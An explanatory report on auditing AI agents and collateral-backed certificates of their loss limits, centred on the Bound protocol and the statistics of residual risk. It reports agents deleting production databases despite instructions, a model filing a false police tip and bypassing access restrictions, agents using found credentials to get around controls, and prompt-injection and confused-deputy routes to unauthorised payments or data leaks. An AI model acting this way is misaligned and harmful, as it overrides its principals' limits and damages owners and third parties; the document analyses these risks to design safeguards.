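# Third-party auditing of AI agents and certificates of their loss limits backed by the auditor's collateral

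## What a loss certificate says and who stands behind it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for its owner, such as paying for things, changing files and databases, and entering into agreements. Its mistakes can cost money to its owner and the people it deals with. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that there was no attacker.

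A loss certificate is a statement of a particular agent's loss limit, which is the largest loss of a specified kind that the agent can cause in a specified period. An independent auditor checks the statement, signs it and deposits money, which the auditor forfeits if the statement turns out to be false.

A company might give a purchasing agent a wallet of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar) to buy gift cards. Cryptorefills, a Dutch seller of gift cards and mobile top-ups, already accepts such orders with no human at the checkout, according to The Paypers' *Cryptorefills enables x402 payments for AI agents at checkout*. If the agent misread its instructions, or a fraudster tricked it, the owner may refuse to honour the purchase, and the merchant may have no way to get back card codes it has already sent. Existing payment systems offer little guidance, because their rules on authorisation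 and liability assume that a human took part directly. The specification for AP2, a protocol for agent payments, is meant to fill this gap.

Bound, short for the Containment Certificate Protocol, is a spring 2026 design for loss certificates. It keeps them on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that the merchant's software can query. For example, when the merchant asks for a certificate, the agent might present one with a loss limit of $50,000 per 24 hours, the example figure in Bound's *Deployed Contracts*. Following the procedure in Bound's *Verify a Certificate*, the software confirms that the certificate is active, compares the limit with the largest loss the merchant will accept, and looks up the collateral locked to back it. According to Bound's designers, this takes about 50 milliseconds.

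The loss limit is easy to misread, and Bound's own documents use it in two ways. Under the verification guide, a merchant rejects an agent whose limit is above the loss the merchant can tolerate. The sample code in Bound's *SDK Patterns* rejects an agent whose limit is below the transaction amount. The code treats the limit as a kind of credit line, so an agent that can do more damage qualifies for larger transactions. An agent can pass both tests, but only the first concerns safety. Even then, a cap on what leaves the agent's wallet protects the owner more directly than it protects the merchant, who stands to lose gift cards.

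### The parties

The developer is the company that builds or runs the agent (Bound's term is "operator"). It wants strangers to deal with its agent without negotiating terms each time. Only the developer knows how good its controls are, and Bound's *Game Theory* treats this as the central difficulty. Voluntary disclosure has not solved the problem. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports that of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge and other universities, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no data from third-party tests.

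The auditor is the outside party that checks the developer's claims and signs the certificate. It knows what it tested and what it skipped, and it wants to earn its fee, win more clients and get its deposit back. Its signature may cover less than a quick reading suggests. Bound's *Auditor Workflow* lets an auditor sign for one narrow matter, such as whether the compensation fund exists, and treats the signature as valid only for the day of signing.

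A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent and relies on the certificate. The merchant is one, and the agent's own user can be another. For example, in Bound's *Wallet Delegation*, a person lets a shopping agent spend $500 a day, and the wallet software requires a certificate for any allowance above $100. Counterparties know little beyond how large a loss they could bear.

A challenger disputes a certificate and collects a reward if the dispute succeeds. Challengers typically know of one specific flaw. Some flaws are easy to find. For example, Bound's *Transaction Scenarios* describes a bot that watches the public balance of a developer's compensation fund and files a challenge when the balance falls below the certified amount.

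Finally, the insurer takes over losses in return for a premium, and sees claims from more agents than anyone else does. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to start selling small and medium-sized businesses a policy in January 2027 that covers misdirected transactions and agents exceeding their authority. An insurer that bases its premiums on the loss limit has its own reasons to care whether the limit is accurate.

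### Why an agent's track record is weak evidence

ERC-8004, a proposed standard with registries live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, lets users post feedback about an AI agent so that others can check its record before dealing with it. The case for loss certificates starts from the view that such records deserve little trust.

One reason is that an agent's outputs vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats "outcome consistency", whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails when it repeats the same task, as a quantity to measure separately, because language models have randomness built in. Bound's launch essay, *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* (2026), goes further and calls scoring an agent on its history a category error, since the score describes a probability distribution and not a character.

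Actuaries routinely evaluate probability distributions, and a long record gives a fairly good estimate of a fixed failure rate. Rare, expensive failures are harder to assess. If an agent has completed 1,000 independent transactions without a failure, the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If one failure can cost $50,000, the average loss could still be as high as about $150 per transaction.

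The calculation also assumes that the same agent carried out all 1,000. But the company that supplies the underlying language model can change it without touching the agent's own code, and the merchant will see the same name at the same address. According to the essay, such a change makes a reputation built over months irrelevant. The reputation may still be partly relevant, since a new version may behave much like the old one, but the merchant cannot find out how relevant, so this makes little difference when deciding whether to ship goods.

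A new identity costs almost nothing, so a developer whose agent has a ruined record can retire it and start again under a fresh address. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) links this to the older problem of "cheap pseudonyms" in online markets. Good records can also be faked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback entry is enough to fabricate a reputation on ERC-8004 registries, at a cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the network. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues in which more than 98% of feedback entries on three networks had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to any task. Better registries could fix some of this, for instance by accepting feedback only from people who can show that they dealt with the agent, but the agent itself could still change overnight and no longer match its record.

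The company behind the agent, however, does not change overnight. Bound's essay accepts that a firm with a ten-year record of running well-controlled agents deserves more trust than a newcomer, because the firm persists and others can hold it to account. The essay understates this concession, since a merchant dealing with a well-known company that has assets and a legal address may not need a certificate at all. Certificates matter most for developers with no such record. Hu and Chen present this as an advantage of their scheme, in which a new developer can pass audits by respected specialists instead of spending years building a reputation.

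The auditor's reputation still matters, though. Merchants following Bound's verification guide look up how many certificates the auditor has signed and how many of those challengers have overturned. An audit firm is more stable than an agent, so its record is more useful. But an auditor may have no overturned certificates either because its work was careful or because nobody checked it.

### Capping the loss instead

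If nobody can predict the agent's behaviour well enough, the alternative is to limit the losses it can cause. This requires hard limits, which are constraints that the agent cannot change, persuade or bypass through its own actions. The standard example is a spending cap enforced by a program outside the agent. A human supervisor does not qualify, because the agent might persuade the supervisor. Residual losses are those that can still occur within the hard limits, outside their scope, or when the limits fail. The PocketOS deletion would have been a residual loss under any spending cap, because the agent did the damage without spending money.

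A loss certificate resembles several more familiar documents but differs from each of them. A safety evaluation measures how an agent behaves under test, whereas a loss limit is supposed to hold however badly the agent behaves. A management-system audit, such as certification to ISO 42001, examines how a company runs its AI work, not what a given agent does. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* draws this distinction in reviewing AIUC-1, a newer scheme that does test agents. An insurance policy pays for listed losses after they occur and need not restrict what the agent can do. A reputation score summarises past conduct but does not limit the size of the next loss.

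### Three sums of money

Discussions of collateral for agents tend to conflate three deposits that have different owners and purposes. The amounts below use Bound's example of a $50,000 limit, and the bond is calculated as 5–10% of that limit, the range given in Bound's *Protocol Explained*.

| Sum | Who locks it away | What it is for | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Developer | Compensating people whom the agent harms | $150,000 |
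| Developer's bond | Developer | Penalty for cutting corners on the controls | $2,500 to $5,000 |
| Auditor's stake | Auditor | Penalty for signing a false certificate | $1,500 |

A merchant who loses $20,000 through the agent claims the money from the reserve. The auditor's stake is too small to cover the claim and isn't meant to. When a challenge succeeds, the auditor forfeits the stake ("slashing", in blockchain usage). The challenger receives 30%, and the system destroys 20% so that nobody can profit by challenging their own certificate. Bound's documents differ on who receives the remaining half. *Money Flows* assigns it to a pool for "verifiers", Bound's word for counterparties, while the project's pitch to a programming competition gives it to the experts who judge the dispute.

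The audit fee is separate from all three deposits. The developer pays it into escrow at the start, and the auditor receives it only after the certificate expires and a grace period passes. If a challenge succeeds, the fee goes back to the developer, which is odd when the developer's own controls were at fault.

### The state of the Containment Certificate Protocol

Bound is the fullest published design combining a certified loss limit, a developer's reserve and an auditor with money at risk. Related designs omit one of these parts or arrange them differently. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) ties an agent's budget to a certified tier but leaves the design of collateral to future work. Hu and Chen have an insurer both post the stake and inspect the agent, which merges two of the roles above. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the agent's provider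 deposits collateral behind specific promises, for example that the agent will email only one named address, and users who prove a violation collect from that deposit. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but the registry was nearly empty as of April, according to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026).

Bound is still at an early stage, with only design documents and a prototype. The essay is a draft for discussion from March 2026, and Bound's *Product Requirements Document* (2026), from April, is version 0.1, with the authors' names still blank. The team presented the prototype at ETHGlobal Cannes 2026, a programming competition, and the organiser lists it in ETHGlobal's *Find a Project*. The pitch, Bound's *The trust policy layer for agent spending and delegation* (2026), describes the whole system as the work of a weekend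 and lists security audits and a launch on a live network as next steps.

The contracts (programs that hold and move the money) run on the test network of Hedera, a public ledger, and hold mock dollars. The published list has a contract for the reserve and one for the auditor's stake, but none for the developer's bond. The requirements document set a target of two or three pilot certificates with real agents and auditors, but there is no public record that any were issued.

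As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Bound has moved to a live network. Hedera itself introduced spending accounts for agents in October, with limits and approved merchants set on the ledger, so hard limits are being developed without Bound. No Bound certificate has been tested by a real loss. The percentages and dollar amounts in Bound's documents are settings and projections, and nobody has yet observed how auditors behave under them.

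### Two opposed claims about the auditor's stake

Bound's designers claim that the stake deters false certification. A false certificate is one whose stated facts were untrue when the auditor signed, whether through fraud or carelessness. The designers project that an honest auditor with 25 clients earns about $1.4 million a year, while one that signs without testing can expect to lose more than $5 million through forfeited stakes and lost reputation. Whether these projections are roughly right depends heavily on the exposure probability *q*, the chance that someone discovers a false certificate and proves it false while the stake is still locked. If an auditor expects *q* to be near zero, a stake of any size does little to deter it.

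The opposing claim is that the stake gives auditor and developer a shared reason to hide failures. Suppose the auditor learns a month after signing that the spending cap never worked, and no one else knows except the developer. If the failure becomes public, the developer may lose its bond and reserve, and the auditor may lose its stake. If both keep quiet until the certificate expires and the grace period ends, both get their money back. That would be collusion even without an explicit agreement, and it would lower *q*, on which deterrence depends. Bound lists collusion between developer and auditor as a threat and counters it with rewards for challengers and limits on how many agents one auditor may certify. Hu and Chen, who give an insurer the role that Bound gives the auditor, leave the problem open. Both claims can be true, because a larger stake increases what the auditor could lose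 by signing a false certificate and also what it could lose by admitting to one afterwards.

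## Stating the loss limit and checking that it holds

Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent pay suppliers from a wallet of stablecoins, and a contract outside the agent blocks any payment that would take the day's total above $10,000. The natural loss limit is $10,000 a day. Bound's *Certificate Schema*, which defines the fields of a Bound certificate, gives the same figure, because it sets the limit to the tightest spending cap that the agent cannot influence. This figure is right only if the agent cannot cause a loss any other way.

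### Listing the routes to a loss

The developer starts by listing everything the agent can do that might cost somebody money, with the constraint on each action. Suppose this agent can also send email and forward invoices to the finance department's agent, which has its own wallet and a cap of $40,000 a day.

| What could go wrong | Constraint | Can the agent influence it? | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
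| The agent pays a fraudster from its own wallet | Contract caps the day's payments | No | $10,000 a day |
| The agent makes a bad payment above $500 | A manager approves it | Yes | Already counted in the row above |
| The agent gets the finance agent to pay a fake invoice | Contract caps the finance agent's payments | No | $40,000 a day |
| The agent orders goods on credit by email | None | – | No limit |

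The two wallets together can lose $50,000 a day, five times the figure from the purchasing agent's own cap. The lowest cap is the loss limit when every payment has to pass through all the caps, but caps on separate routes must be added together. Caps must also cover the same period before they can be compared or added. Bound's *Publish Your First Certificate* lists a cap of $1,000 per action and another of $10,000 a day. A merchant can't use the smaller number as the daily limit, because an agent may take many actions in a day.

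The credit order is a bigger problem because no constraint blocks it, so the loss can grow until the supplier refuses to extend more credit. The developer can take away the agent's email, or restrict the certificate to payments from named wallets and make that restriction obvious. It can't keep the same loss limit by just omitting the row for credit orders.

A cap can also apply to the wrong quantity. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example from options trading. An agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys a second contract that lets it sell 100 shares at $95. It collects a net $1 per share. If the shares become worthless, it loses $5 a share on the two contracts, less the $1 it collected, or $400 in all. If misleading text leads the agent to skip the second contract as a waste of money, it could lose $99 a share,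 or $9,900. A cap on order size would still let the order through, because the order is no bigger.

Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems through which language models trade options, and found that 13 could reach an unlimited loss. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model before sending an order. A loss limit for agents like these needs to cap the loss itself, but only 4 of the 22 computed the largest possible loss and enforced a ceiling on it.

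### Which constraints count

The developer then sorts the constraints into those the agent can influence and those it cannot, and computes the limit as if every constraint the agent can influence had failed. In the example, this means ignoring the manager's approval. The hard limits in Bound's *Agent-Independent Containment* are a spending contract with a mathematical proof that its code does what it should, a tamper-resistant device that holds the signing keys, and a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The paper rules out human approval, reputation checks, and rate limits in an editable settings file.

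An instruction to an agent is a constraint the agent can influence, however firmly it is worded. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes telling an agent how much budget remains, which the agent may ignore, from having an external monitor halt it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged an instruction to leave production alone, but no mechanism enforced the freeze.

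Some constraints that look external depend on the agent itself. The American broker tastytrade requires agents to include a token from a trial run with each order. According to Wang and Saxena, the agent that places the order also obtains the token, so the check shows only that two of the agent's own requests match.

Bound is sometimes inconsistent about which controls an agent can influence. Its plain-language guide treats approval by three of five human keyholders as a hard limit, but a human supervisor as something the agent can influence. Three people are harder to fool than one, but an agent can send the same convincing story to all five, and they may well work in the same office. The sample certificate in Bound's schema even marks a kill switch as independent of the agent, although only the developer can press it. Moving the kill switch to the controls the agent can influence wouldn't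 change the sample's $50,000 limit, which comes from the spending cap alone, but it may greatly change the number of days on which the agent could lose $50,000.

The certificate records the result of this sorting. It identifies the agent and developer, gives the dates of validity, and lists each constraint with its amount, its period, the mechanism that enforces it, whether someone has formally verified it, and whether the agent can influence it. There are seven types of constraint: spending limits, forbidden actions, secure hardware, delays on large transactions, multiple signatures, kill switches, and windows for reversing a transaction. The certificate also gives the reserve, the computed limit, the auditors' signatures with the scope of each, and the developer's insurer, if any. The developer also names the model and outside services the agent depends on, but nobody verifies this list.

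The schema has no field for who can change a spending cap. A contract that the developer can edit with a single key is more secure than a settings file, but the developer can still raise the cap, so a counterparty would want to know where the key is kept.

### Testing the constraints one by one

Bound's *Protocol Lifecycle* lists five things for an auditor to examine. For spending limits, the auditor reads the source code, confirms that the deployed program matches it, and tries to break the cap. For permissions, the auditor tries to gain more access than the agent should have and checks how the developer sorted the constraints. For the reserve, the auditor checks that the balance is sufficient, that the lock works, and that the developer cannot create the currency at will. The auditor also checks any secure hardware and tests the means of recovery, for example by pressing the kill switch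 to see whether the agent stops.

A failed attempt to exceed the cap doesn't prove that the cap works. Suppose the auditor has a copy of the purchasing agent pay $9,000 and then $1,001, and the second payment fails. The cap may have blocked it, but the test wallet may also have run low, or the agent may have declined because its instructions mention a budget. *Bounded Loops* recommends checking which test fails when the enforcement is deleted. The auditor therefore removes the cap from the copy and repeats the payments. If the second one still fails, the first test was no evidence about the cap. The paper recommends this check because its own system turned out not to enforce one of its stated limits, even though the system's spending bounds had already been proved and everything an operator could inspect looked correct.

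Documents are less reliable than such tests. When Wang and Saxena looked up what agents may trade at the broker Robinhood, a support article described only purchases of options, where the buyer can lose no more than the price paid. The order tool's documentation also allowed agents to sell options against shares or cash in the account. The two descriptions imply different loss limits, and an auditor would have to place orders to find out which holds.

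### Permissions that are safe singly and unsafe together

The finance agent is in the table because someone thought to include it, but each permission behind that row looks harmless, since one agent may read invoices and the other may pay them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such permissions combine. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment service makes the payment because it can check the credential but not where the request came from. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its authority.

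Information can escape in the same way. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes every permission check while it reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company. The paper's remedy is to attach permissions to the data instead of the tools. Each document carries a list of places it may be sent, a summary inherits that list, and a text made from two documents may be sent only to places on both lists. In tests on 82 tasks with five models, this cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of legitimate tasks. Because some attacks still succeeded, a worst-case loss calculation has to include this route.

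To find these routes, an auditor maps everything the agent can read, everything it can write to or pay, and every tool or agent in between, then follows each path from end to end. Testing permissions individually doesn't replace the map. In the *ToolGuardian* (2026) experiments, a permission checker without the rules that connect data sources to destinations still judged single actions correctly but failed on harmful combinations.

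Bound requires the map only for its highest class of certificate. A purchasing agent would normally need only the middle class, so its auditor could test both wallets thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and certify a loss limit of $10,000 a day without the map. Bound's guide for auditors mentions gaps between permissions as part of an audit of the permission model. A merchant would have to check that the auditor signed for the permission model and not only for the contracts.

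### From a daily limit to a total loss

If the developer has dealt with the other routes by disconnecting the finance agent and the email account, the figure of $10,000 a day is correct, and the reserve then depends on the certificate's class. Bound has three classes: C1 for small tips and tiny payments, C2 for online shopping and moderate financial transactions, and C3 for managing a company's treasury. The last two columns below are calculated from the cap and the period of validity.

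| Class | Who checks | Reserve | Valid for | Most the agent can lose in that time | Excess over reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The developer itself | $10,000 (1×) | 90 days | $900,000 | $890,000 |
| C2 | Independent auditor | $30,000 (3×) | 60 days | $600,000 | $570,000 |
| C3 | Independent auditor, with formal verification | $50,000 (5×) | 30 days | $300,000 | $250,000 |

Bound's *Glossary* defines the reserve ratio against the largest loss per period, and here the period is a day, so a reserve of three times the limit covers only three days of maximum losses. If the agent starts paying a fake supplier and nobody notices for ten days, it can lose $100,000 without ever exceeding its $10,000 daily cap. The reserve would not cover $70,000 of that, yet the certificate would remain accurate throughout.

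In general, the largest total loss is the cap multiplied by the number of periods that pass before someone notices the fault and stops the agent, so detection time matters as much as the cap. A C2 reserve is sufficient only if someone does both within three days, and a C1 reserve only if they do so within one day. Bound's schema records the cap, the period and who may press the kill switch, but has no field for how quickly anyone would notice a fault.

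A usable certificate would therefore need to be more specific on three points. First, it should state how the period resets. If the allowance renews at midnight, an agent can spend $10,000 just before and $10,000 just after, and a 72-hour fault can use up four allowances, or $40,000. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Second, it should give a maximum detection time and the evidence for it, such as a daily check, by someone other than the agent, that payments match deliveries. Third, it should specify who or what stops the agent, how long that takes, and what happens to payments already on their way.

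Stopping the agent automatically when losses reach a threshold can still let them go well past it if they are detected late. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that shared a risk limit, with a circuit breaker that halted them once observed losses reached the limit. Total losses were 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered losses instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when it registered them 50 steps late in a 1,000-step simulation. A fake supplier causes such a delay, because the payments look normal until the goods fail to arrive.

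The alternative is to cap total spending. If the purchasing agent could spend only $30,000 over the life of a C2 certificate, the reserve would cover every payment it made, however late anyone noticed a fault. But that averages $500 a day, a twentieth of the original allowance. The developer could let a reviewer renew the allowance after checking past purchases, which is probably what most companies would want, but the limit would then depend on someone the agent might mislead. Mohammadi's simulation shows a similar drawback. A shared budget that counted each purchase before it went through kept losses within the limit. It allowed all the routine purchases before a sudden rush to buy, but only 14% of those during the rush.

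Bound's launch essay offers a different test for the size of the reserve. The reserve must be at least the largest possible loss multiplied by the probability that all the hard limits fail. With a possible loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of failure, a reserve of $10,000 would pass. The test makes sense for an insurer with hundreds of such agents, because it pays out the average loss across them. But a merchant dealing with one agent would have only $10,000 in the reserve to cover a $1 million loss. The formula also leaves out losses that occur while the hard limits work as designed, as in the ten-day example.

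### Harms that involve no payment

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

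A spending cap would not have prevented the false tip, because the model spent nothing. The list of prohibited actions was also incomplete: Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Even a complete list would have given only limited protection, because these were instructions and not hard limits. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes this route altogether.

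Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A C2 certificate lasts 60 days, and Bound's timeline adds a 14-day grace period before everyone gets their deposits back. If such a certificate had started on the day of the tip, Anthropic would have discovered the incident two days before the deposits were due back and told the police a week after that due date.

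Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and other cases as having had minimal real-world impact. In one group of cases, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. A payment monitor would not detect this harm, which is a payment the agent did not make.

Other harms of this kind can be much more expensive. An agent can leak customer records or destroy code. *Bounded Loops* cites one that set out to clear a project's temporary files and erased an entire drive. An agent can also create legal obligations. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of American law, explains that nearly every state recognises contracts made by software even if no human reviewed them, so an agent with a $10,000 cap could commit its owner to a far larger purchase.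 In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a false statement its website chatbot had made to a customer. Companies could also face claims for negligence, breach of privacy or unauthorised access to computers. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would add civil and criminal liability for companies whose agents hack into systems.

Bound's requirements document states that a certificate does not assign legal liability, which is reasonable for a technical standard, but a merchant could easily take the name "worst-case economic loss" to include lawsuits. Converting every harm into dollars would not solve this because, as Mohammadi points out, leaked data, unavailable systems and damaged reputations have no natural common unit with money and may need separate budgets.

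A certificate could follow the same approach and give each kind of harm its own limit. For the purchasing agent, it might allow payments of up to $10,000 a day, access to at most 500 supplier records, no web form submissions, and writing only to a folder with a daily backup. Each can be a hard limit that an auditor tests. A supplier can then decide how much the exposure of its record would matter. Bound's certificates can already list forbidden actions, but their loss limit is computed only from spending caps.

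### How a correct limit goes out of date

The auditor's signature covers the agent only as it was on the day of the audit, so Bound requires a new audit and a new certificate after a material change. The developer is the first to know about a change and has to decide whether raising a cap, adding an email tool or connecting a second wallet is material. Since a new audit costs money, the developer has a reason to decide that it isn't. The certificates' short lifetimes limit the damage, but an agent that gains an email tool the day after its audit can carry a misleading C2 certificate for 59 days. Software could detect some changes, for example by comparing the current cap with the certified one before each transaction, but such a check would miss a new tool on the developer's own servers.

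A certificate's dates also need checking. Bound's complete example of a C2 certificate runs from 1 April to 1 June, which is 61 days, one more than Bound's rules allow.

A reserve can shrink after the audit if the developer withdraws money or claims are paid. Bound's design prevents early withdrawal by locking the money in a contract until the certificate expires and the grace period ends. Claims can still reduce the reserve. After one payout of $20,000, the purchasing agent's reserve would hold $10,000, enough to cover one bad day. The balance check in Bound's verification guide protects a merchant against earlier claims, but not against other merchants whose claims arrive first after a shared failure.

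If many agents rely on the same contract, one bug in it would make all their certificates wrong at once, and all their counterparties would file claims together. Bound suggests but does not require that counterparties check how many of the agents they deal with share a contract or an auditor. Its published validation rules also don't require each agent to have a separate reserve, so an auditor should check that the same $30,000 does not back fifty certificates.

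Agents can together cause a large loss even when every contract works. In Mohammadi's simulation, 50 agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, each stayed within its own cap, but their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the owner's limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. These numbers depend on the simulation's parameters, but it seems realistic that many agents would respond to the same signal in the same way. In recordings of real test runs, one instruction planted in a shared resource led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. Fifty certificates could therefore all be correct without telling the owner, or a supplier that sells to the whole fleet, how much the agents could lose in total.

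### How hard a hard limit is

Bound's documents are inconsistent about how much a hard limit guarantees. The plain-language guide describes constraints that an agent "physically cannot circumvent". Bound's *The Cage Is Probabilistic* argues that no limit is absolute, and its argument is stronger. Contracts can have bugs. Two systems that are secure separately can have a gap between them, and an agent can find it by accident. A formal proof removes many errors in the code, but it relies on the proof software, the compiler and the ledger working correctly. It also covers only what someone thought to specify, so a flawless proof of the $10,000 cap would not have covered the finance agent.

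Hard and influenceable constraints can both fail, but they still differ, because a more persuasive model makes the manager less reliable without changing the contract.

Bound's definition also requires that the agent cannot weaken the constraint, however capable it becomes. That is hard to defend for agents that are good at breaking into computers. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials they had found to bypass access controls. An agent that finds the key to its own spending contract could weaken the limit without having to persuade anyone. A constraint that was hard for last year's model to break may not be hard for its replacement, even if the constraint hasn't changed.

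Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail separately. Bound's *Risk Function, Not Risk Score* gives the example of three layers that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 cases. If a single stolen key opens all three, they fail together once in 20 cases, or 400 times as often. The $10,000 on the purchasing agent's certificate is the most it can pay out on a day when the contract works, so a merchant needs a separate estimate for days when the contract fails.

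## Estimating the losses that hard limits leave open

Suppose the purchasing agent also answers suppliers' questions, looking up a record and sending a reply 10,000 times a day. Its spending cap can't stop it from sending one supplier's bank details to another. No hard limit covers this kind of loss, so the auditor can only estimate how often such leaks happen and how much they cost.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

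The auditor tries 5,000 test questions and finds no leaks. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each question, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

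*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. For 5,000 tests, the limit is 0.06%, or up to six leaks a day at 10,000 replies a day. If each leak costs $500 to fix, that is $3,000 a day, or $180,000 over the 60 days of a C2 certificate. The $500 is an assumption, because tests without a failure provide no data on what a failure costs.

The true rate could be far lower, but showing this takes many more tests. The auditor needs 30,000 clean tests to certify at most one leak a day, and 1.8 million to certify at most one in 60 days. A single failure among the 5,000 tests raises the limit on the rate to about 0.095%, or nine or ten leaks a day.

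A developer can also abuse the formula. An agent that leaks 0.06% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If the developer can order a fresh batch after each failure without fixing anything, it will probably have a clean batch by the fourteenth attempt. The auditor therefore has to fix the number of tests in advance and count every test of that version, including those in failed batches.

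### Which number to call a limit

Multiplying a failure rate by a cost gives an average loss, which can hide very different risks. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 daily cap loses nothing on 98% of days, $1,000 on 1.5% of days and the full $10,000 on the remaining 0.5%. The last column below assumes that the cap fails on those worst days and the agent loses $1 million instead.

| Measure | Meaning | Cap works | Cap fails on the worst days |
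|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average over all days | $65 | $5,015 |
| 99% quantile | Loss the agent stays at or below on 99% of days | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Mean loss beyond the quantile | Average over the worst 1% of days | $5,500 | $500,500 |
| Maximum | Largest possible loss | $10,000 | $1 million |

An insurer with thousands of agents needs the expected loss to set a premium. The quantile is useful for deciding how often a reserve may run out, but it is the same in both columns, so the mean loss beyond it is needed to measure how bad the worst days are.

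A merchant who reads "loss limit" expects a figure that the loss won't exceed, and only a hard limit can provide one. A certificate should therefore use the term only for that cap and report residual losses separately, preferably as the mean loss over the worst 1% of days. That mean is hard to estimate. An auditor needs 299 independent days of data to be 95% sure that the largest loss among them reaches the 99% quantile, and only about three of those days can be expected to fall in the worst 1%.

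### A guarantee on the average loss

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that limits the expected loss without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the agent passes a question to an employee whenever its confidence is below some threshold. The auditor first decides what average loss per reply is acceptable, *α*. It then takes *n* past questions with known correct answers, works out what the agent would have lost at each threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold for which

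(total loss on the *n* questions + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *B* is the largest loss that one reply can cause. The expected loss on the next reply is then at most *α*. With 4,999 questions, no losses and a *B* of $500, the method can guarantee an average of $0.10 per reply, or $1,000 a day.

This is a third of the earlier $3,000 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the samples of questions the auditor might have drawn, so the true figure can be higher if the sample is unlucky. The earlier limit is too low for at most one sample in 20.

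The method assumes that the next question is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely. It also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, and that some threshold is strict enough to meet the target. Finally, it requires knowing *B*. A cap on each transaction provides *B* for payments, but nothing provides it for leaked bank details, since a fraudster could use one leak to steal far more than $500.

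### Layers that fail for the same reason

Other layers, such as a filter on outgoing messages, may still stop a leak. The simple formula in Bound's launch essay multiplies the chance of a harmful action by each layer's failure probability and by the loss. It assumes the layers fail independently, but a single stolen key could open all three layers in the earlier example.

Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the three layers still fails 5% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password. That cause disables all three layers 0.5% of the time. The remaining failures coincide about 0.01% of the time, so the total is about 0.51%, roughly 40 times the 0.0125% for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer that depends on the same password would barely reduce that total, so the auditor would do better to find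 out who holds the password.

The essay rejects its simple formula for two further reasons. The agent can weaken the layers through its actions, and both the model and the layers change over time. The replacement formula accounts for these effects in a term for the joint failure of all layers, but Bound offers no way to estimate that term.

### Auditors that share the agent's model

The auditor can fail for the same reason as the agent, too. Nobody reads 5,000 transcripts by hand if another AI system can do it, and that system may run on the same language model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, analyse this case. Let the agent miss a fault with probability *p*_A and the AI auditor with probability *p*_B, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

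*p*_A *p*_B + *ρ* √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

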